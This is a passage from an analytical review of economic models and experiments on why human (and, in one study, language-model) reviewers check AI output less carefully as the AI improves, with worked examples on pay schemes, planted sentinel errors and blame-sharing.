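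### Why Qi and Wang need wrong beliefs and Dell'Acqua does not

The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model knows exactly how precise the AI is, but her accuracy can still fall as the AI improves. Qi and Wang find no fall without a mistaken belief because they measure the total number of successes rather than accuracy.

After an upgrade, a worker could keep her old routine, reviewing each project for the same time and completing the same number, and more would succeed because the AI is better. If her beliefs are correct, she will change her routine only if the new one does at least as well, so her total number of successes can't fall. If her beliefs are wrong, she may choose a routine that she expects to be better but is actually worse.

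The same argument applies to Dell'Acqua's recruiter, but only to her accuracy minus a penalty for effort. That difference rises with every improvement in the AI, but her accuracy alone can fall because she is willing to give up some of it to save effort. Qi and Wang's well-informed worker makes a similar trade when she takes on more projects. Her failure rate rises from 8% to 10%, so she gets worse on Dell'Acqua's measure even though she misperceives nothing.

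Telling reviewers the AI's audited error rate therefore helps in some cases but not others. It removes the fall in output that Qi and Wang describe. It would also have kept team error at 0.85% in the upgrade that cut the AI's error rate from 5% to 2%. It would not help the recruiter Dell'Acqua describes, who already knows how good the AI is.

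## When the reviewer's stakes differ from the organisation's

Dell'Acqua's recruiter gains when she gives up some accuracy to save effort, even if she bears the whole loss from her mistakes. The trade becomes a problem when most of that loss falls on her employer, because she then saves effort at the employer's expense.

### A well-informed reviewer cannot lose from a better AI

Let x be the effort a reviewer puts into each output, d(x) her chance of finding an error, and L what she loses by missing one. Her expected cost is K(x, q) = x + q(1 − d(x))L. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from q₀ to q₁, and her best effort changes from x₀ to x₁. Then

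**K(x₁, q₁) ≤ K(x₀, q₁) ≤ K(x₀, q₀)**

The first inequality holds because x₁ is her best choice with the new AI, so it does at least as well as her old routine. The second holds because the old routine lets fewer errors through when the AI makes fewer. So her lowest total of effort and missed errors can't rise when q falls. The proof works for any detection curve, including those with sudden jumps in effort.

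The invoice clerk's check takes three minutes and finds 90% of errors, and she loses an hour for each error she misses. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, she stops checking. The errors she misses in 1,000 invoices double from 10 to 20, but her total work, including corrections, falls from 3,600 minutes to 1,200. If she kept the books of her own business, and nobody else suffered from a wrong entry, the time saved would be worth the fall in accuracy.

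The proof assumes that the reviewer knows the new error rate, and that the upgrade changes nothing except q. In the last section, a reviewer's new AI made errors half as often, but the errors took twice as long to find. In Lijo's model, this raises her total burden from 18.3 to 21.3 minutes per draft. She can also lose if her employer responds to the upgrade by raising her quota, or by treating each missed error more severely because the AI is supposed to be good.

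### What the organisation loses when checking stops

A wrong invoice usually hurts the clerk's employer more than it hurts her. Suppose it loses the equivalent of 600 minutes of her working time (L_org), which includes her hour of correction, late fees and a dispute with the supplier. The employer also pays for the time she spends checking. Its expected loss per invoice is F + q(1 − d)L_org if she checks and qL_org if she doesn't, so when she stops checking, its loss rises by q × d × L_org − F. She stops when q reaches F/(dL), and at that point the rise is

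**F × (L_org/L − 1)**

or 3 × (10 − 1) = 27 minutes per invoice. The detection rate cancels out, as it did in the formula for the drop in accuracy. If the employer didn't pay for her time, for example because she checks invoices in unpaid overtime, it would lose the full F × L_org/L, or 30 minutes.

| AI error rate | Does she check? | Her loss per invoice | Employer's loss | Employer's loss if she always checked |
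|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | yes | 3.6 min | 9.0 min | 9.0 min |
| just above 5.56% | yes | 3.3 min | 6.3 min | 6.3 min |
| just below 5.56% | no | 3.3 min | 33.3 min | 6.3 min |
| 4% | no | 2.4 min | 24 min | 5.4 min |
| 2% | no | 1.2 min | 12 min | 4.2 min |
| 1% | no | 0.6 min | 6 min | 3.6 min |
| 0.2% | no | 0.1 min | 1.2 min | 3.1 min |

The employer would like the clerk to keep checking until the AI's error rate falls to F/(dL_org), or 0.56%. Between 0.56% and 5.56%, the employer wants her to check and she would rather not. An upgrade that cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% saves her 2.4 minutes per invoice but loses the employer three. The employer is better off than at 10% only if the error rate falls below 1.5%.

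The reviewer's stakes can also be higher than the organisation's. A clerk who fears dismissal over a trivial slip may have an L of 600 minutes when the employer loses only 60. At an AI error rate of 1%, she would still check, and each check would take three minutes and save the employer about half a minute.

When effort varies continuously, a gap in stakes needn't make an upgrade harmful. Lijo's reviewer, who finds errors at a constant rate, holds the team error rate at κ/L, where κ is the five minutes she takes on average to find an error and L is her loss from each one missed. If L is 590 minutes, the team error rate is 0.85%. An employer that loses ten times as much from each missed error would prefer 0.085%. Her choice depends only on the product q × L, so bearing a tenth of the loss has the same effect as believing that the AI errs a tenth as often. The employer's loss therefore follows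 Lijo's formula for over-trust, κ(r − 1 − ln r), with r = L_org/L. At r = 10, the employer loses 33.5 minutes per draft compared with having her check as much as it would like. This loss is the same at every AI error rate above 0.85%, so a better AI doesn't make it worse. The employer gains from each upgrade because she reaches the same accuracy in less time.

#### When the employer pays for the AI

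A reviewer and her organisation can also disagree when they value a missed error equally. In the model of Qi and Wang, the firm pays to run the AI on each project and the worker doesn't, so she takes on more projects, and puts less effort into each, than the firm would like. In the earlier example of a worker who divides a 40-hour week among projects, if the AI fails on 20% of projects and running it costs the firm a fifth of the value of a successful project, she reviews each project for 3.8 minutes and 9.3% of her 49 projects fail. The firm's profit would be highest if she did 48 projects and reviewed each for 5.1 minutes, in which case 7.3% would fail. Her choice raises the failure rate by two points but lowers the firm's profit by only about a tenth of a project's value a week.

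A worker who underrates the AI can therefore suit the firm. If she believed that the AI failed on 25% of projects instead of 20%, she would review for exactly as long as the firm wants. For this reason, Qi and Wang find that correcting workers' beliefs need not raise profit when workers underrate the AI, though it is particularly valuable when they overrate it. They also find that charging workers the AI's full running cost can raise profit when the AI is cheap or small. As the AI becomes more expensive, the firm should pay a larger share, because otherwise workers stop using it.

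### Paying for correct output

An employer that wants more checking can pay for it. The simplest method is a bonus, b, for each correct output. An unchecked output is correct with probability 1 − q and a checked one with probability 1 − q(1 − d). Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by b × q × d. She checks only if this covers the cost of the check, so

**b ≥ F/(qd)**

Suppose F is $1, roughly three minutes of work at $20 an hour, and d is 0.9. The bonus must then be at least $22 when the AI errs in 5% of outputs, and over $1,100 when it errs in 0.1%. The required bonus grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, because the reviewer's work changes the result less and less often. She still collects the bonus almost every time, so the employer pays almost all of this money for outputs that the AI got right by itself.

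Bastani and Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a partly AI-generated summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that a rational firm may respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

The case of the invoice clerk's employer illustrates all three responses. Suppose the clerk's only stake in errors is her bonus, and a loss of 600 minutes per wrong invoice comes to $200.

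| AI error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Employer's cost with the bonus (pay and missed errors) | Employer's cost without checking | Team error under the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5.56 | $9.44 | $40 | 2% |
| 10% | $11.11 | $13.00 | $20 | 1% |
| 5% | $22.22 | $23.11 | $10 | 5% |
| 1% | $111 | $111 | $2 | 1% |
| 0.1% | $1,111 | $1,111 | $0.20 | 0.1% |

At an AI error rate of 5%, a check costs $1 of effort and saves the employer $9 in expected losses. But the employer would have to pay $22 an invoice to get it, so it goes without. The employer abandons checking when the AI's error rate falls to about 7.8%, although checks remain worth the time they take until the rate falls to 0.56%. Like the employer in Athey and colleagues' model, it would rather have the AI that errs 20% of the time than the one that errs 5%.

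According to the Wharton summary, organisations also do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of outputs overall, but all of its errors fall in a known tenth of the work, where it is wrong half the time. Under the bonus formula, the employer needs a bonus of only $2.22, and only on that tenth, so its average pay is 21 cents per output instead of $22. The reviewer still catches 90% of errors. Few real AI systems fail so predictably, but the comparison is a reason to value an AI with reliable confidence scores.

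#### Fines instead of bonuses

The paradox depends on the employer being unable to fine the reviewer. If it could fine her $1,111 for each wrong output at an AI error rate of 0.1%, she would have the same reason to check as with the bonus. She would miss an error in one output out of 10,000, so her fines would average 11 cents per output. A flat wage of $1.11 per output would cover the fines and her effort, and the same wage would be enough at any AI error rate, as long as the fine rose as errors became rarer.

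But at $20 an hour, one fine would equal seven days' pay, and a reviewer who had checked everything could still be fined through bad luck. Few employees would accept that, and many could not pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* therefore assumes that pay can't be negative.

### Other ways of paying for accuracy

The same paper proves two theorems on whether a better pay rule would help. The first covers pay that rises linearly with accuracy. Sustaining any given effort then requires expected pay of at least C/q, where q is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort. The second covers any rule that pays more when more outputs are right, including bonuses for high average accuracy, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Expected pay must then grow at least as fast as log(1/q) if the reviewer is risk-neutral, and faster if she is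 risk-averse. When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/q grows 50-fold and log(1/q) only 2.3-fold, so the second theorem allows much cheaper rules than the first.

The proof of the second theorem starts from the fact that extra effort raises accuracy only in proportion to the AI's error rate, q. As the AI improves, pay must therefore rise more steeply with accuracy. At an accuracy of x, the slope must be at least C/(1 − x), and integrating this gives a logarithm. This step requires a single pay rule that keeps the reviewer working at every AI error rate from 0 to 1. An employer that has audited its AI needs a rule only for that AI's error rate.

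Suppose that rate is 0.1%, and the employer pays a bonus of $3,600 for every batch of 2,500 outputs that contains no errors after review. If the reviewer checks every output, at a burden of $2,500, she has a 78% chance of the bonus, compared with 8% if she checks none. The difference is worth just over $2,500 to her, so she checks them all, since checking only part of the batch is never better for her than both of the other options. The employer's expected pay is $1.12 per output instead of $1,111, so the cost of incentives has almost disappeared.

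This works because a long batch almost certainly contains an AI error, so the reviewer's effort matters again. The batch must therefore grow as errors become rarer. At three minutes a check, a batch of 2,500 outputs takes 125 hours to review, and a diligent reviewer still has a 22% chance of getting nothing. At an error rate of 0.01%, she would need a batch of 25,000, which is more than seven months of full-time work. The employer must also find out whether every output was right, which may take as much work as the review did. So accuracy-based pay becomes impractical as the AI approaches perfection, though it can remain affordable for longer than the theorem suggests.

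### Paying for planted errors

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes paying reviewers to find errors that the employer has planted. Each task has probability ρ of being a *sentinel task*, in which the employer knows the right answer and deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI output. The employer pays a bonus, b, for each sentinel task the reviewer gets right, and no other pay depends on her answers.

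Checking now earns her ρ × d × b on average, so she checks if b is at least F/(ρd). With sentinels in 5% of tasks, a check that costs $1 and a detection rate of 0.9, the smallest sufficient bonus is $22.22. She earns it on 4.5% of tasks, so her expected pay is $1 per output. In the paper's general version, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and she stops when the burden of a little more effort equals the increase in her expected bonus. Neither condition depends on the AI's error rate.

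The employer then has to decide whether the checks are worth paying for. With an AI error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who examines 1,000 ordinary outputs finds 0.9 errors, so each error she catches costs about $1,100. The clerk's employer loses $200 per wrong invoice, so it should let the AI work alone at that error rate. Sentinel tasks would still help a hospital or a bank that loses far more than $1,100 from a single error. They help the clerk's employer when the error rate is between about 0.56% and 7.8%, where checks are worth their cost but a bonus for correct output is too expensive.

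#### What the scheme assumes

The reviewer must not be able to tell sentinel tasks from the others. The paper suggests two ways of making them. The employer can reuse mistakes that its AI made and somebody later corrected, which look natural but may be in short supply. Or it can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, but the results may look odd. When outputs are numbers, a small change may fall within the margin a careful reviewer would accept, and a large one may be obvious. The paper argues that imperfect sentinels matter less when finding an error is much harder than fixing it, as in proofreading, because the reviewer still has to read everything.

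The scheme also assumes that a reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's answer. On yes-or-no tasks, she can instead reverse every answer without reading anything and collect every bonus, because the AI's answer on every sentinel task is wrong. In the example above, she would earn $1.11 per output and make 99.9% of the ordinary outputs wrong. The employer can prevent this by also paying for correct answers on another 5% of tasks, where it knows that the AI's answer is right. If it pays $22.22 for each correct answer on both kinds of task, a reviewer who always accepts or always reverses earns half of the bonuses, so checking is again worth the effort. Expected pay rises from $1 to $2.11 per output and still doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is.

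The paper tests its scheme on survey and protein data, and reports that the scheme costs 70% to 80% less than other methods for estimating a quantity with the same precision. The tests assume that annotators respond to pay as the model predicts, including that their detection rate rises in proportion to effort. The savings depend on this assumption, and the tests don't show whether real reviewers would keep checking.

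### When being wrong alone is worse than being wrong with the AI

In all of these examples, accuracy falls because checking takes effort. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) shows that accuracy can fall even when looking at the evidence takes no effort, because of how blame is shared. A person who follows the AI into a mistake can share responsibility for it, while a person who wrongly overrules the AI bears it alone.

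Suppose a reviewer must decide whether claims are covered by a policy. A share p of them, more than half, are covered. The AI gives its view, which is right with probability a. The reviewer has her own view, which is right with probability h. The two views are independent, given the truth, and both are at least as reliable as always answering "covered". Her payoffs are

- U₁ if she is right and the AI is wrong
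- 1 if both are right
- −1 if both are wrong
- U₄ if she is wrong and the AI is right

U₁ is at least 1 and U₄ is at most −1, so whatever she decides, she is at least as happy for the AI to have been wrong. What matters is the *gain ratio*,

**γ = (U₁ + 1)/(1 − U₄)**

γ is what she gains by contradicting an AI that is wrong, divided by what she loses by contradicting one that is right. She contradicts the AI only if she thinks the probability that it is wrong is above 1/(1 + γ). If γ is 1, the threshold is 50%, and she gives the answer she thinks is more likely to be right. If being wrong alone concerns her more, γ is below 1 and she wants stronger evidence before she disagrees.

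#### Three ways of using the AI

Lagziel and Tsodikovich prove that one of three strategies is best for her, depending on these quantities. They write the conditions for each strategy using the logit of a probability, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which is 0 at x = 0.5 and grows as x approaches 1.

- She follows the AI regardless of her own view if ln γ ≤ logit(a) − logit(h) − logit(p).
- She follows her own view regardless of the AI's if ln γ ≥ logit(a) − logit(h) + logit(p).
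- In between, she uses both, and refuses a claim only if she and the AI both think that the policy doesn't cover it. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this the guided strategy.

(They leave out values of γ so high that she would contradict the AI even when her own evidence agreed with it.) Team accuracy is a under the first strategy and h under the second. Under the guided strategy it is

**h + p × a(1 − h) − (1 − p)(1 − a)h**

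The second term counts covered claims that she would have refused if the AI hadn't correctly called them covered. The third counts uncovered claims that she would have refused if the AI hadn't wrongly called them covered.

#### A case with numbers

Suppose 55% of claims are covered, the reviewer is right 80% of the time on her own, and ln γ is −0.6. The value of ln γ would be −0.6 if, for example, she gained nothing extra from being right alone but her payoff for being wrong alone were −2.64 instead of −1. She then contradicts the AI only when she thinks it is more than 64.6% likely to be wrong.

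| AI accuracy | Her strategy | Team accuracy, ln γ = −0.6 | Team accuracy, ln γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | her own view | 80% | 80% |
| just below 64.2% | her own view | 80% | 80% |
| just above 64.2% | guided | 74.2% | 80% |
| just below 72.8% | guided | 78.2% | 80% |
| just above 72.8% | follows the AI | 72.8% | 80% |
| 80% | follows the AI | 80% | 81.6% |
| 85% | follows the AI | 85% | 85% |

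The second column describes the reviewer whose ln γ is −0.6. When the AI's accuracy passes 72.8%, which Lagziel and Tsodikovich call the *dependency threshold*, team accuracy falls from 78.2% to 72.8%. The fall comes from the 18.5% of claims that she thinks are covered but the AI classifies as not covered. At the threshold, the AI is wrong on 64.6% of these claims. She knows this, but if the AI were any more accurate, the odds that she is right would be too low for her to risk being wrong alone, so she would refuse them all. In their own example, with 60% of cases in the common state and γ at one half, accuracy drops from 81% to 75%.

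Team accuracy drops a second time in this case, when the AI is 64.2% accurate, and the paper's proposition doesn't address this drop. Below that point she ignores the AI. Just above it, she starts to approve claims she thinks aren't covered whenever the AI classifies them as covered, although her own judgement is still more accurate than the AI's. Team accuracy falls by 5.8 points and returns to 80% only when the AI is 80% accurate.

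The reviewer in the attention model had similarly unequal stakes, losing 60 minutes from a false override and 30 from a missed error. Her accuracy fell gradually because she could choose how strong her evidence would be. Here, the reviewer's evidence is a single view of fixed reliability, so her strategy changes all at once.

Both drops shrink as the gap in payoffs closes. At the dependency threshold, team accuracy falls by 5.4 points when ln γ is −0.6, by 2.5 points at −0.3, by 0.8 points at −0.1 and not at all at 0. When ln γ is 0, the reviewer changes strategy where the old and new strategies are equally accurate, so team accuracy stays at 80% until the AI is 76.6% accurate and rises from there. If γ is above 1, because she enjoys outdoing the AI, she is too slow to rely on it, and team accuracy jumps when she does. An increase in her own accuracy can then make the team less accurate.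 With an 80% accurate AI, 60% of cases in the common state and γ at 2, team accuracy falls from 81% to 75% when her own accuracy passes 75%, because she stops listening to the AI.

The proof that a better AI can't hurt the reviewer also no longer holds once blame is included, because it assumed that a missed error always loses her the same amount. While she ignores the AI, her own mistakes look worse as it improves. Her expected payoff falls from 0.42 to 0.39 as the AI's accuracy rises from 55% to 64%, although her work hasn't changed.

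The remedy is to make the reviewer's loss from a mistake the same whether or not the AI made it too. The employer could reduce the penalty for a wrong override from −2.64 to −1, or raise the penalty for following a wrong AI to −2.64. Alternatively, it could keep both penalties and pay her 2.64 instead of 1 for being right when the AI was wrong. Each change sets γ to 1. Lagziel and Tsodikovich note that such adjustments typically still work after small changes in the accuracy of the person and the AI, so an employer wouldn't need to recalculate them at each upgrade. Some of the penalty may be beyond the employer's control, though. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite estimates of the psychological cost to tennis umpires of being overruled by a machine, and a reviewer may also worry about a lawsuit or a professional body asking why she ignored the AI's advice.

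## What experiments have found

Under the models, people who know how accurate their AI is should put less effort into reviewing a more accurate one, at least once it is good enough to be worth reviewing. They should then catch a smaller share of its errors, and over some range of AI accuracy the team should make more mistakes with the better AI. Experiments with people support the predicted fall in effort fairly well, but the evidence that team accuracy falls is much weaker.

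### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 freelance recruiters. Each went through 44 applicants for a software job that needed strong mathematics, deciding one by one whether to invite them to an interview. He built the applications from an OECD survey that measured people's mathematical ability, so he could score every decision. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

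He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems. One always gave the right answer. Another, right about 85% of the time, was the best of the algorithms that some 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study. The third, right about 75% of the time, combined two middling algorithms from that study. The instructions stated each system's accuracy, and recruiters practised on 12 applicants with feedback, eight of them with the AI. The results cover the other 32 applicants and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

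The table adds his estimated differences between groups to the averages for recruiters without AI. The figures in brackets are the standard errors of those differences.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% (1.5) | 74.4% (1.4) | 84.8% (1.8) |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 (0.13) | 7.16 (0.12) | 7.84 (0.13) |
| Seconds per applicant | 20.2 | 30.2 (2.8) | 18.8 (1.7) | 18.8 (1.7) |
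| Clicks per applicant | 8.1 | 8.7 (0.4) | 8.2 (0.4) | 8.1 (0.4) |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% (1.4) | 74% (0.8) | 85% (1.5) |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each applicant than those with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference came from the 75% AI adding time. This pattern is consistent with effort first rising and then falling as the AI becomes more accurate. The screen hid each part of the application behind a button, so clicks measured how much a recruiter opened, and the groups hardly differed. Recruiters with the 75% AI therefore seem to have read the same material for longer.

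Recruiters' share of right decisions was one percentage point lower with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a score from 1 to 10 that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. A right decision made with extreme confidence scores 10, and a wrong decision made with extreme confidence scores 1. The p-value for this difference is 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables. A recruiter can raise her score without making more right decisions, by being more confident when she is right and less confident when she is wrong.

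The experiment was also too small to find the dip that Dell'Acqua's own model predicts. If half of the applicants are good, the model predicts a team error rate at most about 0.6 percentage points higher with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, however much effort it takes to examine an applicant. The p-value of 0.52 implies a standard error of about 1.5 points for the gap, so the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of more than four points. Detecting a 0.6-point gap would have taken roughly 50 times as many recruiters. The lack of a clear difference in decisions is therefore no evidence against the model.

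Dell'Acqua doesn't report how often recruiters caught the AI's errors, but we can calculate it from his averages, because a recruiter who departs from the AI's recommendation is right only when the AI is wrong. The averages are consistent for the perfect AI, which recruiters followed 84.9% of the time while being right 84.8% of the time. With the 85% AI, they must have caught about half of its errors and wrongly overruled about a fifth of its right answers. With the 75% AI, they must have caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. If they had ignored this AI and made their mistakes independently of it, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, but they followed it only 53% of the time. Perhaps some recruiters deliberately contradicted it, or the measure counts something other than plain agreement. Either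 way, we can't tell from these data whether people catch fewer errors when the AI is better.

He also concludes that the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who described themselves as having considerable experience, the 75% AI raised the score by 0.29 (standard error 0.14), compared with 0.12 (0.27) among the others. The extra time was similar in both groups, at 10.9 and 9.2 seconds. The less experienced group was small, so its estimates are imprecise. The difference between the two score gains is smaller than its standard error of about 0.3, and the data are compatible with experience making no difference.

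#### Criticisms

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well", had made "a few mistakes" and had left the company "very pleased", while the 75% AI had performed "well", had made "some mistakes" and had left the company "pleased". They may have responded to the praise, and Collins suspects that the number had no effect. He suggests describing the 85% AI in the more modest words. If recruiters then stayed attentive, better wording would solve the problem. He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

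Collins also notes that the recruiters with the 85% AI did much worse than the AI alone, and he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His point limits what the experiment can show about effort. A recruiter who made no effort and accepted every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time. The real recruiters were right 74% of the time because they overruled the AI too often, and they overruled even the perfect AI in 15% of cases. Less effort can lower a team's accuracy only if the effort was improving on the AI's answers, which it mostly wasn't in this experiment.

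In the experiment, recruiters with the better AI were right 2.1 points more often than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Some accounts go beyond this result, including Ethan Mollick's in *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with none. In December 2024 the paper on the experiment was still an unpublished working paper, and its pre-registration (the plan Dell'Acqua filed beforehand) was under embargo. Agarwal and colleagues still cited the 2022 version in August 2026.

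### Fact-checkers with more or less information from one AI

In the first of two stages in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, fact-checkers each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true, and always saw GPT-4o's estimate. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning a $20 lottery. They learned the right answer after each statement. Their accuracy curve V has no hump in the middle, which implies that better information should not make them less accurate.

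In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements under five different arrangements, in random order. Three of these left every decision to the person and varied only what she learned from the AI:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per statement | Used outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48.3 | 69% |
| One of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 44.6 | 63% |
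| The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 44.6 | 63% |

Randomly assigning people to an AI that reports only three levels or one that reports exact probabilities is close to varying the AI's quality at random, since three levels are less informative. People who saw the three levels spent 8% less time than people who saw nothing, but were right 3.6 percentage points more often. Going from three levels to exact probabilities had no detectable effect on effort or accuracy. If better information had lowered accuracy by making people put in less effort, people who saw exact probabilities should have been less accurate than those who saw three levels.

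People did cut their effort where the models predict. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, seeing that estimate reduced the time they spent by seven seconds. When the estimate was between 25% and 75%, the reduction was about one second, which may be chance. But the lost time had little effect on how often people would have been right on their own evidence alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's estimate lowered this by only 0.1 points overall, though it fell by 2.7 points (standard error 1.3) for statements that the AI rated as probably false. These figures assume that the AI affects people's evidence only through the effort that the researchers measured, so they would not reflect any loss from people spending as long on the page but thinking less.

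Even when the AI was confident, its help more than made up for people's reduced effort. When the AI gave a statement less than about a 40% chance of being true, people who didn't know its view were right 61% of the time. People who were shown that such statements had a 24% chance of being true were right 73% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. On statements the AI rated above 68%, seeing this information raised accuracy from 74% to 78%. As with the recruiters, people lost accuracy mainly by overruling a confident AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true.

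Agarwal and colleagues contrast the 9% to 11% drop in effort they found with the drop of nearly 40% among the recruiters, but their figure compares people who saw the AI's estimates with people who didn't, while the recruiters' figure compares a better AI with a worse one. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with the 85% accurate AI spent only about 7% less time, a difference that chance could explain.

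The experiment's main limit is that it used only one AI, which was right 73% of the time, about as often as the people it helped. The invoice clerk's accuracy drops when her AI is right well over 90% of the time and checking adds only a few points. The paper includes predictions but no measurements for people working with an AI like GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Workers with a stronger or a weaker model

Kong and colleagues reanalyse ChatBench, an experiment that randomly assigned online workers either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. The workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The reanalysis covers 315 workers who first answered on their own, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer.

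| | AI alone | Worker with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |

Teams were more accurate with the better AI, which counts against a fall in team accuracy as AI improves. But team accuracy rose by only 5.6 points, while the AI's accuracy rose by 9.7. Workers followed GPT-4o in only 70% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Kong and colleagues simulate a rule that weighs the two answers by how likely each is to be right. The rule follows GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised team accuracy by 2.6 points.

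ChatBench is a weak test of the effort models, though, because workers had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. They had done most of their thinking before they could leave it to the AI. An office that made reviewers decide first would also keep them from leaving the thinking to the AI, but the reviewers would then be doing the whole task instead of checking the AI's answer.

#### Overlapping evidence as a rival explanation

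If a team does worse with a better AI, reduced effort may not be the reason. Workers may instead count evidence twice when they share it with the AI, which Kong and colleagues call *correlation neglect*. Their model multiplies the AI's evidence by a weight β for how much the worker trusts it. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she ignores the overlap completely, an AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone only if

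**λ > 1 − β/2**

and only while the AI is weak. Suppose she is right 76% of the time on her own, gives the AI full weight (β = 1) and already holds 90% of its evidence. An AI that is right 65% of the time lowers her accuracy to 75.1%. She regains her 76% when the AI reaches about 74%, and with an AI as accurate as she is, she is right 76.6% of the time.

Double-counting lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the dip occurs at a different level of AI accuracy than in the effort models. If the overlap between the AI's evidence and the worker's stays constant as the AI improves, the formulas imply that accuracy falls only while the AI's evidence is less than half as informative as the worker's, whatever weight she gives it. For someone who is right 72% of the time alone, like the recruiters, that means an AI that is right less than about 66% of the time. The imperfect AIs in the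 recruitment experiment were right 75% and 85% of the time. Double-counting could therefore explain lower accuracy with the 85% AI only if that AI's evidence also overlapped more with the recruiters' than the 75% AI's did. It would not explain why the recruiters spent less time.

The ChatBench data also give little support to the idea that teams lose accuracy by double-counting information the person and the AI share. Workers gave the AI only about 0.29 of the weight it deserved, so overlap would have to exceed 86% before the AI could lower their accuracy. Kong and colleagues estimate that overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and about 20% in mathematics, the subject where it was highest. The estimates also rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely. Double-counting may matter more when a person and an AI read the same few documents.

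### Comparisons with no AI

Experiments that compare people with and without AI test a different claim, but they show that less time and lower accuracy can occur together. Lijo re-examines a study that gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes, and those who also got an overview of how to write prompts were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. According to Lijo, over-trust could produce this pattern, but so could correct beliefs combined with low stakes, because a wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for a consultant.

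By contrast, in a study of physicians that Lijo tabulates, those with AI spent 119 seconds longer on each case and scored higher on reasoning than those without it. Neither study varied how good the AI was, so they don't show how a better one would change the results.

### AI reviewers who know the error rate

Lijo's experiment, which fits the effort models best, used a language model as the reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer switched between checking everything and checking nothing near the error rate at which checking stopped being worthwhile. Lijo fixed the hypotheses, design and analysis after a pilot of 66 trials on other company filings, then ran 540 sessions.

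Lijo's results imply that the team's accuracy would fall as the AI's error rate dropped from 10% to 5%, but he couldn't observe this directly because only one of his drafts at 5% contained an error, and none at 2% did. The reviewer caught every planted error when it looked up all nine figures, so no errors got through at AI error rates of 10% and above. At 5%, it skipped the full check in 46% of reviews. If it looked up nothing in those reviews, about 2.3% of finished briefs would contain an error. On the same assumption, about 1.5% would at an AI error rate of 2%.

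The reviewer looked up either every figure or none, which wasn't quite the best strategy. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Lijo estimates that looking up one figure would have been better than either, by less than a minute a draft at an error rate of 2% and by about four minutes at 5%. A reviewer who made such partial checks would have a smoother and smaller dip.

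When the reviewer believed the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it left a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. Based on its instructions, this over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an expected 135 minutes to errors.

Lijo says that his experiment shows nothing directly about people. It is relevant to organisations that have one AI check another's work, because telling the reviewer that each check has a cost may be enough to make it stop checking.

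### What a decisive test needs

Dell'Acqua, Agarwal and colleagues, and Lijo all kept the stakes fixed. Varying the stakes would distinguish the effort explanation from the alternatives. If people stop checking the AI to save effort, higher stakes should change the point at which they stop, but there is no reason for that point to move if the cause is the wording of the instructions or double-counted evidence.

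Suppose that a check takes one minute and finds 90% of errors, and reviewers earn 20 cents for every minute they don't use, which for simplicity is the whole cost of a check. Half of them lose $2 from a starting sum for each error they miss, and the other half lose $8. The stopping thresholds are then 11.1% and 2.8%. Four AI error rates cover both:

| Stated AI error rate | Team error, $2 per missed error | Team error, $8 per missed error |
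|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 8% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

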